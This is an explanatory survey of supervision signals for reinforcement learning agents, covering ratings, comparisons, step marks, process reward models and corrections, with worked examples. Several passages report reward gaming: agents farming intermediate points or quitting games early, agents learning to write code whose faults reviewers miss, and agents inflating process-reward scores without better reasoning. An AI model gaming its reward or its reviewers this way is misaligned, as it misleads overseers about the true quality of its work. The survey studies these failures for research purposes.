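# Supervision signals for reinforcement learning agents beyond rewards and demonstrations

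## What a supervision signal is and how its cost and density are measured

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns how to act by trial and error. A supervision signal is any information about desired behaviour that changes how the agent acts. The traditional signal is a reward, a number that scores what the agent did. The traditional alternative is a demonstration, a complete example of good behaviour. Other signals include ratings, comparisons, corrections and written comments. Kinds of signal differ greatly in price, and by orders of magnitude in how much information a single signal can carry.

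### Agents, rewards and demonstrations

Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the standard formal picture. At each moment the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing: for every state, it assigns a probability to each possible action. One complete attempt, from the starting state to the end, is a trajectory, and its return is the sum of the rewards along the way:

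R(τ) = Σₕ γʰ R(sₕ, aₕ)

Here sₕ and aₕ are the state and the action at step h, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. For a language model, the state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and a trajectory is a finished answer.

Suppose an agent has to write a Python script that adds up a shop's sales over a year. It writes 1,000 tokens in 20 steps of about 50 tokens each, and only one token is wrong. The loop over the months uses `range(1, 12)`, but a Python range excludes its end point, so the script leaves out December's sales. Changing `12` to `13` would fix this off-by-one error.

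A test runs the script, compares the total with the known answer, and returns a fail. This result is an outcome reward, a single score at the end of the trajectory. Policy-gradient methods, the most common training methods for language models, then make the whole trajectory less likely, including the 999 correct tokens. After a pass, they make the whole trajectory more likely. Over many attempts, the correct tokens appear in both successes and failures, so the effects on them roughly cancel, while `range(1, 12)` keeps appearing in failures and becomes less likely. Working out which actions caused the result is called credit assignment, and with only an outcome reward it depends entirely on repeated attempts.

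The test was also easy to write, because somebody knew the right total. Many tasks have no such test. Kaufmann and colleagues ask what a suitable reward would be for a household robot or a car in city traffic, and a rough answer can do harm. Agents have collected points for intermediate achievements without ever reaching the goal, and have quit games early to avoid losing points. Designers can add extra rewards so that the agent doesn't have to wait for a rare success, but these tend to reward behaviour that merely accompanies success most of the time. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that for many real problems, defining a valid reward is as hard as solving the problem.

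A demonstration avoids both difficulties. A programmer writes the script properly, and the agent gets a target for every token with no need for a test. But somebody must be able to do the task well. Kaufmann and colleagues add three limits. An agent that learns from demonstrations struggles to outperform the demonstrator. People often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. And several different goals can explain the same demonstration, so an agent that tries to infer the goal may infer the wrong one.

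Judging whether a task was done well is usually easier than doing it. For example, a shopkeeper who cannot program can still see that a program's total looks too low. Most of the signals between rewards and demonstrations make use of this difference.

### The signals in between

Metz and colleagues surveyed 141 papers on human feedback to agents and found many rarely used types, including gaze and electrical signals from the brain. The following types account for most current work.

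- Ratings: a supervisor scores one attempt, with a thumbs-down or 6 out of 10.
- Comparisons: a supervisor picks the better of two attempts, or ranks several.
- Step marks: a supervisor judges the intermediate steps of an attempt, or finds the first bad one.
- Corrections: a supervisor hands back a changed version of what the agent did, such as the script with `13` in the loop.
- Interventions: a supervisor takes control while the agent is still acting, for instance by seizing a robot's arm.
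- Text feedback: a person, a program or a model puts into words what was wrong or right.
- Token-level targets: a teacher model scores every token of the agent's own attempt.
- Implicit feedback: people reveal approval or disapproval without meaning to label anything, like the user who silently rewrites the loop.
- AI feedback: a model produces the labels in place of a person.

The categories overlap. AI feedback is defined by who supplies the label, which can be a rating, a comparison or a written criticism. A correction can also serve as a comparison, since the supervisor presumably prefers the corrected version to the original. Many systems train a second model, called a reward model, on the labels to predict a score for the agent's new behaviour, so that the supervisor doesn't have to judge every attempt.

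### Cost, information per label and density

People who call one signal "richer" or "more efficient" than another may have any of three quantities in mind.

Collection cost is what it takes to obtain one label: the supervisor's time, skill and wages, plus the computing that produces the attempt. Metz and colleagues divide the human part into mental effort, time and the level of knowledge the task demands. Once someone has written the sales test, running it takes almost no work, but tracing the missing December to a particular loop requires a person who can read Python. Producing the attempt can also take a lot of computing. *bits per sample*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, points out that a language model may have to generate tens of thousands of tokens before it receives a single reward.

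Information per label is how much one label reduces uncertainty about what is wanted, measured in bits. The answer to a yes/no question provides one bit when both answers are equally likely beforehand. Five bits are enough to single out one possibility among 32.

Density is the number of points in a trajectory that receive their own learning signal. A pass/fail result has a density of one, and a target at every token of the 1,000-token script has a density of 1,000. The field uses the term loosely. In *bits per sample*, "denser" can mean that a signal takes less compute per label or that it carries more bits per label, and neither matches the definition above.

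A signal's density doesn't determine how much information it carries. A checker that marks each of the 1,000 tokens as legal or illegal Python gives feedback on every token. But a competent model nearly always writes legal Python, so almost every mark is predictable and the whole set carries next to no information. The checker would also miss the error in `range(1, 12)`, because the line is legal. A single note that token 683 is wrong marks only one token, yet it resolves most of the uncertainty about what is wrong with the script.

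### Two formulas for the information in a label

The first formula covers pass/fail results. If the agent passes a fraction p of the time, one result carries on average at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) bits.

H is the entropy of the result, which measures how uncertain the result is beforehand. It is 1 bit at p = 0.5, about 0.47 at p = 0.1, and about 0.08 at p = 0.01. It falls steeply because an agent with a 1% pass rate nearly always fails, so each failure carries only about 0.014 bits. A success carries 6.6 bits but comes once in a hundred attempts. At an average of 0.08 bits per attempt, the agent needs at least twelve attempts to gather one bit. The formula is symmetrical, so an agent that passes 99% of the time learns just as little per attempt.

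The ceiling therefore depends on the agent as much as on the test. The same sales test gives close to one bit to an agent that gets such scripts right half the time, and almost nothing to a beginner. *bits per sample* uses this to explain why self-play, in which an agent practises against a copy of itself, has worked so well in games. The copy is as strong as the agent, so the pass rate stays near 50%.

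If an agent would have produced the right answer with probability p, seeing that answer gives it −log₂ p bits, so it can learn more from answers it was less likely to find. At p = 0.01, the right answer carries 6.6 bits, while a pass/fail result carries 0.08 bits on average. When N answers are equally likely, the right one carries log₂ N bits.

All this assumes that labels are correct. The second formula deals with labels that are sometimes wrong. If a yes/no label is wrong a fraction e of the time, at random, it carries at most

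1 − H(e) bits.

The subtracted term is the uncertainty about whether this particular label is wrong. At e = 0.1 the ceiling is 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits, so nearly half of the information is lost. At e = 0.5 the label is random and carries no information.

Reviewer errors matter most when successes are rare. Suppose an agent succeeds in 1% of 1,000 attempts, and a reviewer errs 10% of the time. The reviewer passes nine of the ten good attempts and 99 of the 990 bad ones, so only one in twelve of the 108 passes is correct. The errors reduce the information per label from 0.08 bits to about 0.025.

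Metz and colleagues suggest estimating e by asking for the same label several times and measuring the spread. This catches careless errors but not errors that every reviewer makes. For example, if no reviewer checks December, their labels will agree perfectly despite the omission.

### One bug, six signals

The formulas give an upper bound on how much each signal could contribute to repairing the sales script. For the pass/fail result and the comparison, the bound assumes that both outcomes are equally likely. For the two signals that locate the error, it assumes that the script is known to contain exactly one error, which is equally likely to be at any position.

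| Signal | What the supervisor supplies | Ceiling (bits) | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | "Fail" | 1 | 1 |
| Comparison | The better of two scripts | 1 | 1 per script |
| First bad step | Step 14 of 20 | 4.3 | 1 |
| Bad token | Token 683 of 1,000 | 10 | 1 |
| Explanation | One sentence of about 20 tokens | 320 | None until something converts it |
| Full target | The right token at every position | 16,000 | 1,000 |

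The third and fourth figures are log₂ 20 and log₂ 1,000. The last two rest on an estimate by Toby Ord in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. He estimates that a model can learn at most 16 bits from one token of text, which is roughly enough to identify one entry in a typical vocabulary, on the order of 100,000 tokens. He thinks about 3 bits is more accurate for most of a model's initial training on text, because a half-trained model can already guess much of what comes next. At 3 bits per token, the explanation falls to 60 bits and the full target to 3,000. The 3-bit estimate is rough, and Ord checks it by dividing the estimated storage capacity of OpenAI's GPT-4 by the amount of text used to train it.

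Signals with the same density can carry different amounts of information. The first four signals in the table each apply to a single point of the script, but the maximum information they can carry ranges from 1 to 10 bits. Density can also increase without the supervisor providing more information. If training treats the mark on step 14 as proof that steps 1 to 13 were sound, 14 steps receive a signal instead of one.

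Every figure in the table is an upper limit, and a learner can learn far less. Bugs cluster in loops and at boundaries, so a good model can already partly predict where a bug is and learns less from being told its location. Supervisors also make mistakes, which makes their signals less informative. The learner may also be unable to use the signal. For example, the sentence "the loop leaves out December" doesn't change a policy until some procedure turns it into a reward or a target.

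A signal can also carry bits that are irrelevant to the task. To repair the script, the agent needs at most 10 bits to identify the wrong token and at most 16 more to identify its replacement. The full target can carry up to 16,000 bits, so the repair accounts for less than 0.2% of that maximum. Much of the rest encodes incidental choices, such as variable names, the wording of comments and the order in which the script loads its files. The pass/fail result carries far less information, but all of it concerns whether the total is right.

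People who accept the same arithmetic disagree on this last point. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a widely used training library, gives the yield of policy-gradient training as roughly one bit per episode (one complete attempt). Some see that figure as evidence against the method. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that labels itself speculative, argues that a few bits are enough when they are all relevant to the task.

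### Where the advocates part

Advocates of different signals disagree about the cost per useful bit, which is a label's cost divided by the task-relevant information it carries. Cheap labels such as comparisons each carry little information, so their supporters rely on collecting many of them. Supporters of corrections and written feedback reply that a supervisor who has read a script closely enough to fail it can point out the faulty loop with little extra effort. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) regard the trade-off between richness and efficiency as unavoidable, whatever the feedback type.

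They also disagree about whether density helps. In principle it should, because a signal at every step does much of the credit assignment in advance. Kaufmann and colleagues consider fine-grained feedback much easier to learn from, though often tedious for people to give. But *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) reports that training on a very small share of the tokens in a model's answers improved its reasoning about as much as training on all of them, and sometimes more. Those experiments covered mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check, so it is unclear whether the result holds for tasks without a clear right answer.

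The remaining dispute is over reliability. Both formulas assume that the agent is fixed and that labelling errors are random, but neither assumption holds during training. An agent that learns from reviewers' approval can gain more of it by writing better scripts or by writing scripts whose faults reviewers tend to miss. As training shifts the agent towards the second kind, labelling errors become concentrated in the highest-scoring attempts, and a label that initially provided half a bit of information may come to favour worse scripts.

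## Judging behaviour with ratings, comparisons and step marks

Judging behaviour is often easier than demonstrating or explaining it. Knox and Stone (2009) point out in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* that some tasks are too hard for a person to demonstrate. Piloting a simulated helicopter takes an expert, and a team of robots has too many moving parts for one simple controller. Someone who can't fly the helicopter can still tell whether the flight went well. A trainer may also know that the agent did badly without being able to work out why. Supporters of collecting judgements therefore expect more people to be able to give them, on more tasks and with fewer mistakes. Supervisors can judge an agent while it acts, choose between two recordings, or mark a finished attempt step by step.

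### Rating an agent while it acts

In Knox and Stone's method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a trainer watches the agent on a screen and presses one key to approve or another to disapprove. The agent uses these key presses to fit a model, Ĥ(s, a), which predicts how much approval action a would get in state s, and takes the action with the highest prediction. Each press moves the prediction part of the way towards the trainer's feedback. If the trainer presses nothing, the model stays the same, since the trainer may have looked away.

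An ordinary reinforcement learner adds up future rewards, but a TAMER agent considers only the approval it predicts for its next action. Knox and Stone assume that a trainer who approves of a move in Tetris has already considered how it affects the rest of the game. This removes most of the credit assignment problem, but the agent must still determine which recent action a button press refers to. In Tetris this was obvious, because agents made less than one move a second. In Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to gain momentum, a new action came about every 150 milliseconds, so TAMER spread the feedback from each press over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier to allow for human reaction time.

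Nine people trained Tetris agents and nineteen trained Mountain Car agents, and at least a quarter of the trainers on each task could not program. Knox and Stone told the Tetris trainers to expect about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes of real training. By the third game the Tetris agents cleared about 66 lines on average, while the published algorithms that learned without a trainer had cleared five or fewer at that stage. But after thousands of games, the best of those algorithms cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game. Most trainers stopped by their fifth game and said they could not get the agent to play any better.

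TAMER treats a key press as a measure of how good an action is. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people give feedback that way, and found that their ratings of the same action varied with what they had come to expect from the learner. Online workers trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. For the first two rounds, each worker saw a dog that was bad, alright or good at the task. In the third round, every dog took the same detour around the forbidden cells, and workers rated the first step of this route on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was +9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good.

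Reinforcement learning already had a quantity that behaves like this, the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then carries on with its current policy. V(s) is the expected return if it follows its current policy from the start. The advantage is therefore the amount by which an action beats the agent's own average. MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) that uses each piece of feedback f as an estimate of the advantage and changes the policy directly:

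Δθ = α · f · ∇ log π(a|s)

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, α sets the size of the change, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction that makes the action more likely. Positive feedback of any size makes the action more likely, and negative feedback makes it less likely.

Suppose a robot dog can cross a garden through the flower bed (worth 0), along the fence (worth 6) or on the path (worth 10). At first it always takes the flower bed, so its average is 0. A trainer whose praise equals the advantage gives +6 when it tries the fence and +10 when it tries the path. Later the dog takes the path nine times in ten and the flower bed otherwise. Its average is now 9, so the trainer gives only +1 for the path.

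For a TAMER agent, each +1 lowers the prediction for the path from 10. Once that prediction drops below 6, the dog goes back to the fence, even though the trainer has approved of the path every time. For a COACH agent, each +1 makes the path slightly more likely. If the dog tries the fence again, the trainer gives −3, which makes the fence less likely even though it once earned +6.

MacGlashan and colleagues produced the same failure on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Using TAMER, they rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still when it saw a pink ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, it correctly stayed still. After one more reward for staying, weaker than the earlier burst, it drove forward. COACH taught the robot five behaviours in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simple ones and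 failed on the two that the trainer built up from parts. Unlike the virtual dog evidence, the robot trials illustrate the mechanism better than they predict how ordinary users would fare, because the trainer was one of the paper's authors and used the strategies that COACH was designed to handle.

Delays in human feedback complicate both methods. On the TurtleBot, COACH assigned feedback to what the robot had done 0.2 seconds earlier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which combined COACH with deep learning, needed a delay of just over a second for its task and trainers.

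### How comparisons become a score for every step

COACH learns only while somebody is watching, which is impractical when an agent may need thousands of hours of play to master an Atari game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to judge less than 1% of the agent's experience and used the answers to train a reward model that scored the rest. They had people compare two clips instead of rating one, because they found that people's comparisons were much more consistent. Comparisons should also be less affected by the shifting standards seen in the dog experiment, because the supervisor applies the same standard to both clips at the same moment.

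The link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If the reward model gives two clips the total scores R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

With scores of 3 and 2, P is about 0.73. A lead of two points gives 0.88, and equal scores give 0.5. In chess, the difference between two players' ratings similarly predicts how often one beats the other.

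Training adjusts the reward model to make people's choices more probable. The penalty for each comparison is −ln of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks clip 1 and 1.31 if they pick clip 2, so the surprising answer changes the model more. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This lowers the predicted probability of choosing clip 1 from 0.73 to 0.71 and caps every prediction at 0.95, so a careless answer on an obvious pair distorts the model less.

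Nobody has yet scored a single moment of either clip. The per-step score comes from the way the total is built:

R = Σₜ r̂(oₜ, aₜ)

Here oₜ is what the agent observed at step t, aₜ is what it did, and r̂ is one neural network that scores every step of every clip. When a person prefers clip 1, training pushes r̂ up at each step of clip 1 and down at each step of clip 2. Under the plain formula, every push has the same strength, 1 − P, which is 0.27 in the example. If something occurs equally often in both clips, the pushes cancel and its score stays the same.

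Suppose a walking robot is upright, wobbling or fallen at each step. A person prefers the clip "upright, upright, wobbling" to "upright, wobbling, wobbling". The steps the clips share cancel out, so training raises the predicted reward for upright and lowers it for wobbling. The person then prefers "upright, wobbling, wobbling" to "upright, wobbling, fallen", which puts wobbling above fallen. These two comparisons rank all three states, and the reward model r̂ can now score every step of attempts that no person watches. The agent gets a dense reward even though each label carries at most one bit of information. The reward model spreads that information over the steps, on the assumption that whatever tends to appear in preferred clips deserves the credit.

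### The 2017 experiments on Atari and simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Each had a true reward, which the researchers hid from the agents and used to measure success. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then watched pairs of clips, each 1 to 2 seconds long. For each pair, they chose the better clip, called a tie or said they could not compare the two, which took 3 to 5 seconds on average. The researchers trained several reward models on different samples of the answers and selected pairs on which the models disagreed. Contractors compared clips while the agent and reward model trained, so new comparisons covered new behaviour. Each experiment with real people took 30 minutes to 5 hours of human time.

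On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient to just as efficient as those of a simulated supervisor that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. People did better than the simulation on one task, which used a four-legged robot called Ant. The researchers had asked them to favour clips in which the robot stood upright, and this helped. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, agents slightly outperformed those trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward was also higher for behaviour that usually comes just before success.

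Atari was harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the agents learned a good deal on most games, but results varied:

- In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 simulated comparisons matched or nearly matched the true reward.
- In Seaquest and Qbert, simulated comparisons got there more slowly. With human comparisons, the Qbert agent never beat the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.
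- In SpaceInvaders and Breakout, even simulated comparisons never caught up with the true reward.
- In Enduro, a racing game, human comparisons beat the true reward under the same learning algorithm. An agent rarely overtakes a car by chance, and people gave it credit for getting closer.

These experiments are small by current standards. Each human result is a single run, and one of the authors supplied the comparisons for two of the robot tasks. The best support for the claim that people can judge behaviour they cannot demonstrate or specify came from a task with no existing reward. A one-legged simulated robot learned repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which the authors made in less than an hour. It's unclear how anyone would have written a reward for a backflip by hand, and no person could have demonstrated one with that body.

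The researchers also tested scores in place of comparisons by training the reward model to predict the true total reward of each clip. Scores worked much worse than comparisons on the robot tasks, and neither was consistently better on Atari. These scores contained no human error, so errors in human scoring cannot explain the advantage of comparisons on the robot tasks. The researchers suggest that the totals varied so much in size that they were hard to predict. They also preferred comparisons because they had noticed during the work that people are more consistent when comparing than when scoring, but they reported no measurement of this.

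### What a comparison leaves out

A single comparison doesn't show how much better one clip is than the other, but many comparisons together give a partial measure of the gap. If people prefer one clip 73% of the time, the formula puts the gap at one point, and at 88% it is two points. Comparing clips that mix good and bad moments also reveals trade-offs. Someone who prefers "wobbling, wobbling" to "upright, fallen" considers the drop from wobbling to fallen worse than the drop from upright to wobbling.

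Adding five points to every step changes no prediction when the clips are equally long, so comparisons can't fix the reward's zero point, and Christiano and colleagues had to shift and rescale the learned rewards before using them. Comparisons also can't measure a large gap in reward. When everybody agrees about a pair, we can tell from their answers that the gap is large, but not how large. This is a problem for an agent that has to weigh a rare disaster against a frequent small gain, because people will always agree that the disaster is worse, and their agreement doesn't measure how much worse.

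A comparison also leaves out the reason for the judgement, and that information is harder to recover here. If the preferred script has the correct loop and also longer comments, both features get credit. More comparisons help only if some of them separate the two features. Picking pairs on which several reward models disagree is meant to find such pairs, but Christiano and colleagues found that on some tasks it did worse than picking at random.

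Collecting comparisons throughout training mattered more. When the researchers collected them all at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and they repeated the same rally endlessly. This is an early example of over-optimisation, where pushing a learned score higher makes the true result worse. A supervisor who saw one of those rallies could have explained the problem in a sentence, but a reward model has to learn this from further comparisons. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) took a different approach, giving the agent expert demonstrations first and then using comparisons to improve on them.

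### Marking the steps of a solution

A comparison doesn't show why one attempt is better, and this matters more as attempts get longer. A person who compares two 20-step solutions reads both but provides only one bit of information. Step marks keep the judgement simple but apply it to individual steps. A process reward model scores steps by their own correctness, while an outcome reward model learns only from final results.

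In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task, using grade-school word problems. Annotators saw a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. A mistake was major if the step contained an incorrect statement or had to be undone to reach the right answer. Earlier steps were labelled correct, and the marked step and all later ones incorrect. One click per solution was therefore enough to label every step, which gave 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions.

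Step marks barely improved the final answers. Uesato and colleagues drew 96 solutions per problem from a model trained on worked examples and used a reward model to help pick one. The final answer was wrong on 14.1% of problems with the process reward model and 14.8% with the outcome reward model. The differences in reasoning were larger. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the share containing a wrong step was at best 12.4% for models trained by reinforcement learning directly on final answers, without worked examples, and 3.8% for the best method that used step marks in training.

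Outcome reward models did almost as well here, which weakens the case for step marks. Their scores agreed more closely with the annotators' step marks than with the final results they were trained on. Reinforcement learning against such a model cut reasoning errors from 12.4% to 5.5% without any human step marks or worked solutions in training. These percentages are rough. The 3.8% could be anything from 0.5% to 7.1%, depending on whether both annotators or only one had to find a mistake.

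*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, then used harder, competition-style mathematics problems and far more labels. It released PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 step marks on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were valid but unhelpful or subtly misleading. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. For most of the project, they stopped marking a solution at its first negative step.

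Stopping at the first mistake also supports the economic argument for step marks. If a solution is correct, a full set of positive marks gives the same information as a pass, but if it is wrong, the marks also show where the first mistake is. Without an answer key, a person can only establish that a solution is wrong by finding a mistake in it, so recording the location takes almost no extra work. The location is also the informative part, since failure on a hard problem is expected.

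Lightman and colleagues mostly asked people to label solutions that the current reward model rated highly but whose final answer was wrong, because the model must have misjudged at least one step in each. In a smaller simulation, they estimated that selecting solutions this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as selecting them at random.

The process reward model is a language model trained to predict each step's label after the last token of that step. One pass over a solution gives the probability that each step is correct, and the solution's score is the product of these probabilities. A single bad step is therefore enough to give a solution a low score. Twenty steps at 0.99 each give 0.82, but if one of them drops to 0.1, the score falls to 0.08.

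The model selected from up to 1,860 attempts at each problem, and its selections were correct for 78.2% of a 500-problem test set. On recent exam questions in physics, chemistry, calculus and competition mathematics, with 100 attempts per question, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

The two large reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues added a fairer test. They trained small reward models on identical solutions and varied only the kind of label, which the large process reward model supplied in place of human labellers. The models trained on step marks did better at every dataset size. Lightman and colleagues think a small number of step marks performs about as well as a large number of outcome labels, which would explain the earlier tie, and that step marks do better as their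 number grows. Both tests show that step marks help to select good answers, but neither trained the model that wrote the solutions, so they don't show whether an agent learns better from step marks.

### Step labels without people

Most budgets can't cover hundreds of thousands of human step marks, and *StepWiser* (2025) calls such annotation generally infeasible for larger and more varied datasets. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labels steps automatically. It cuts a solution off after a given step, has a language model finish it eight times, and checks the eight final answers. The step's "soft" label is the fraction of answers that are correct, and its "hard" label is 1 if at least one is correct and 0 otherwise.

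In the sales script from the previous section, seven of eight continuations that start just before the loop with `range(1, 12)` might give the right total. Of eight that start just after it, perhaps only one does, by adding December, which the loop leaves out. The soft label drops from 0.875 to 0.125, which locates the bug. The hard label is 1 in both places, so it doesn't reveal the bug.

Wang and colleagues used hard labels anyway, because they fit easily into ordinary language-model training. They then used the result to train an agent, the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B, with a reward at the end of every step. Its accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on grade-school problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on competition problems. With an outcome reward model instead, it reached 81.8% and 31.3%, about two percentage points lower on each.

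Labelling all 20 steps of a script takes 160 continuations. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a common shortcut, which uses binary search to find only the first bad step. The search tests the middle of the solution, discards one half and repeats, so 20 steps need about five tests, or 40 continuations. Labels made from continuations also contain many errors, and *SCAN* (2025) names this noise and the amount of computing required as the two main problems with labelling this way.

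The clearest evidence of how much the noise matters comes from *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models. They trained process reward models on labels from three sources: people (PRM800K), a large language model asked to check each step, and continuations. They then tested whether the models could find the first wrong step in a solution, or recognise that there was none. This test gives an F1 score, which here balances accuracy on flawed solutions against accuracy on sound ones. A second test was to pick the best of eight solutions, judged only by the final answer.

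| Source of the step labels | Training samples | Finding the first error (F1) | Picking the best of 8 (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| A model acting as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| No reward model, most common answer | – | – | 66.2 |

Human labels were by far the best for finding mistakes, even with less than a third of the data. The gap was wider still on the hardest problems, where human labels scored 44.3 and continuations scored 19.8. But the order reverses in the last column, and no reward model beat a simple vote among the eight answers.

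Zhang and colleagues trace the reversal to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. On a test that checks only the answer, a reward model that marks these solutions down for the fault scores lower than a more lenient one. Many published process reward models had in effect turned into outcome reward models, with their lowest scores concentrated on the final step. As a remedy, the researchers kept only the solutions for which the judging model and the continuations agreed on where the error was. About 40% remained, and training on them worked about as well as training on all the judging model's labels.

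### When a step looks wrong but leads to success

Zhang and colleagues argue that the success rate of continuations is the wrong measure for a process reward model, because it estimates how likely a solution is to succeed rather than whether a step is correct. In mathematics the two can differ, since a strong model can recover from a false step and a weak model can make a mistake after a correct one.

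For agents that act in the world, it is much less clear that correctness is the better standard. Suppose an agent looking for the shop's sales data opens the wrong folder, reads the file list and learns where the data is. A supervisor marking steps one at a time might well call this a mistake, and an agent trained on such marks would learn to avoid looking around. The step would get a good label if it were judged by continuations, because attempts that include it tend to succeed. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) states that the correctness of an agent's individual actions is not clear-cut, and that developers have to estimate it from eventual outcomes.

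Those estimates depend on which model writes the continuations. A soft label is an estimate of V, the expected success of a particular policy from a particular point. In a text-only task, the change in the label from one step to the next is an estimate of that step's advantage. The same step can therefore get a good label with a weak model and a bad one with a strong model, just as the same detour in COACH earned praise for a bad dog and punishment for a good one. The labels have to be renewed as the agent improves. For an agent that sends emails or changes files, labelling also requires returning to the same situation eight times, which is possible in a simulator but often not in a live system.

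Interest in step rewards for such agents has still grown. *ToolPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark of process reward models for agents that call external tools, gives the usual reason, which is that a single result at the end of a long task is often too little to guide the decisions along the way. *AgentPRM* (2025) applies process reward models to language-model agents, and *PRO-CUA* (2026) applies process rewards to agents that operate a computer. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists process reward models for web browsing, code security and finance.

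The main worry about process reward models is that agents learn to exploit them. These models are trained and make mistakes, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns against using one as the main reward because an agent can raise its step scores without reasoning any better. The risk of exploitation was also among the reasons DeepSeek gave for dropping process reward models from its reasoning model R1.

Some recent work therefore tries to keep feedback on steps without a learned judge of steps. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* has a program check each step against fixed rules for the kinds of input and output it may have. This check needs no labels and involves no learned judge that the agent could fool, but it would miss the December bug, just as a check for legal Python would. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a checking model only to predict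 whether a solution is right. Predicting this well requires finding the faulty steps, so the model gets better at judging steps without seeing any step marks. Uesato and colleagues had noticed a similar effect in their outcome reward models four years earlier.

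## Correcting behaviour by intervening or changing what the agent did

A correction gives an agent something better than what it did, such as a different action, a changed path or a few seconds of someone else's steering. With a step mark, the agent learns only which step was wrong and has to find a better one itself. Most research on corrections comes from robotics, where a supervisor can push a robot's arm or take over the controls, though people also correct agents in words and by editing their drafts.

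Roboticists who favour corrections also argue that corrections come when the learner needs them. A skilled driver who demonstrates a route stays in the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain no examples of how to get back from the verge, where a learner may end up after its first steering mistake. A supervisor who lets the learner drive and corrects its mistakes provides those examples.

Corrections should also carry more information per action than demonstrations, since an agent learns most from right answers it was unlikely to find. Once an agent is fairly competent, most of a new demonstration repeats what it would have done anyway, while corrections focus on the actions it would have got wrong.

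### Why imitation errors compound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) put the argument about timing into mathematical form in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Plain imitation trains a policy to predict the expert's action in the states that the expert visited. Suppose the policy picks a different action with probability ε in those states, and the task has T steps that each cost between 0 and 1. The learner's total cost J then satisfies

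J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

One factor of T arises because the learner can make its first error at any of the T steps. The other arises because an error can take the learner into states it never saw in training, where it may keep making errors until the end. The bound is tight, meaning that quadratic growth in T does occur on some tasks.

Suppose an agent has to write a row of As, and its only input is the last letter it wrote. The expert's row contains nothing but As, so "copy the last letter" and "always write A" fit the demonstration equally well. The agent learns to copy, and once in 1,000 letters it slips and writes the wrong one of A and B. When it follows the expert's row, each slip costs one letter. When it writes alone, a slip turns every later letter into a B until the next slip turns them back. Ross and colleagues cite a formula that fits this case, which gives the expected number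 of wrong letters as

T/2 − (1 − (1−2ε)ᵀ⁺¹) / (4ε) + 1/2

With ε = 0.001, the agent gets 4.7 letters wrong in a 100-letter row and 17.7 in a 200-letter row, so doubling the length almost quadruples the errors.

### How DAgger keeps errors from compounding

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy learns to imitate the recordings.
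2. The current policy performs the task, mistakes included, and the system records the states it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the action the expert would have taken there.
4. The new labels join all the earlier ones, and a new policy learns to imitate the expert on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the policy that does best on a validation test is kept.

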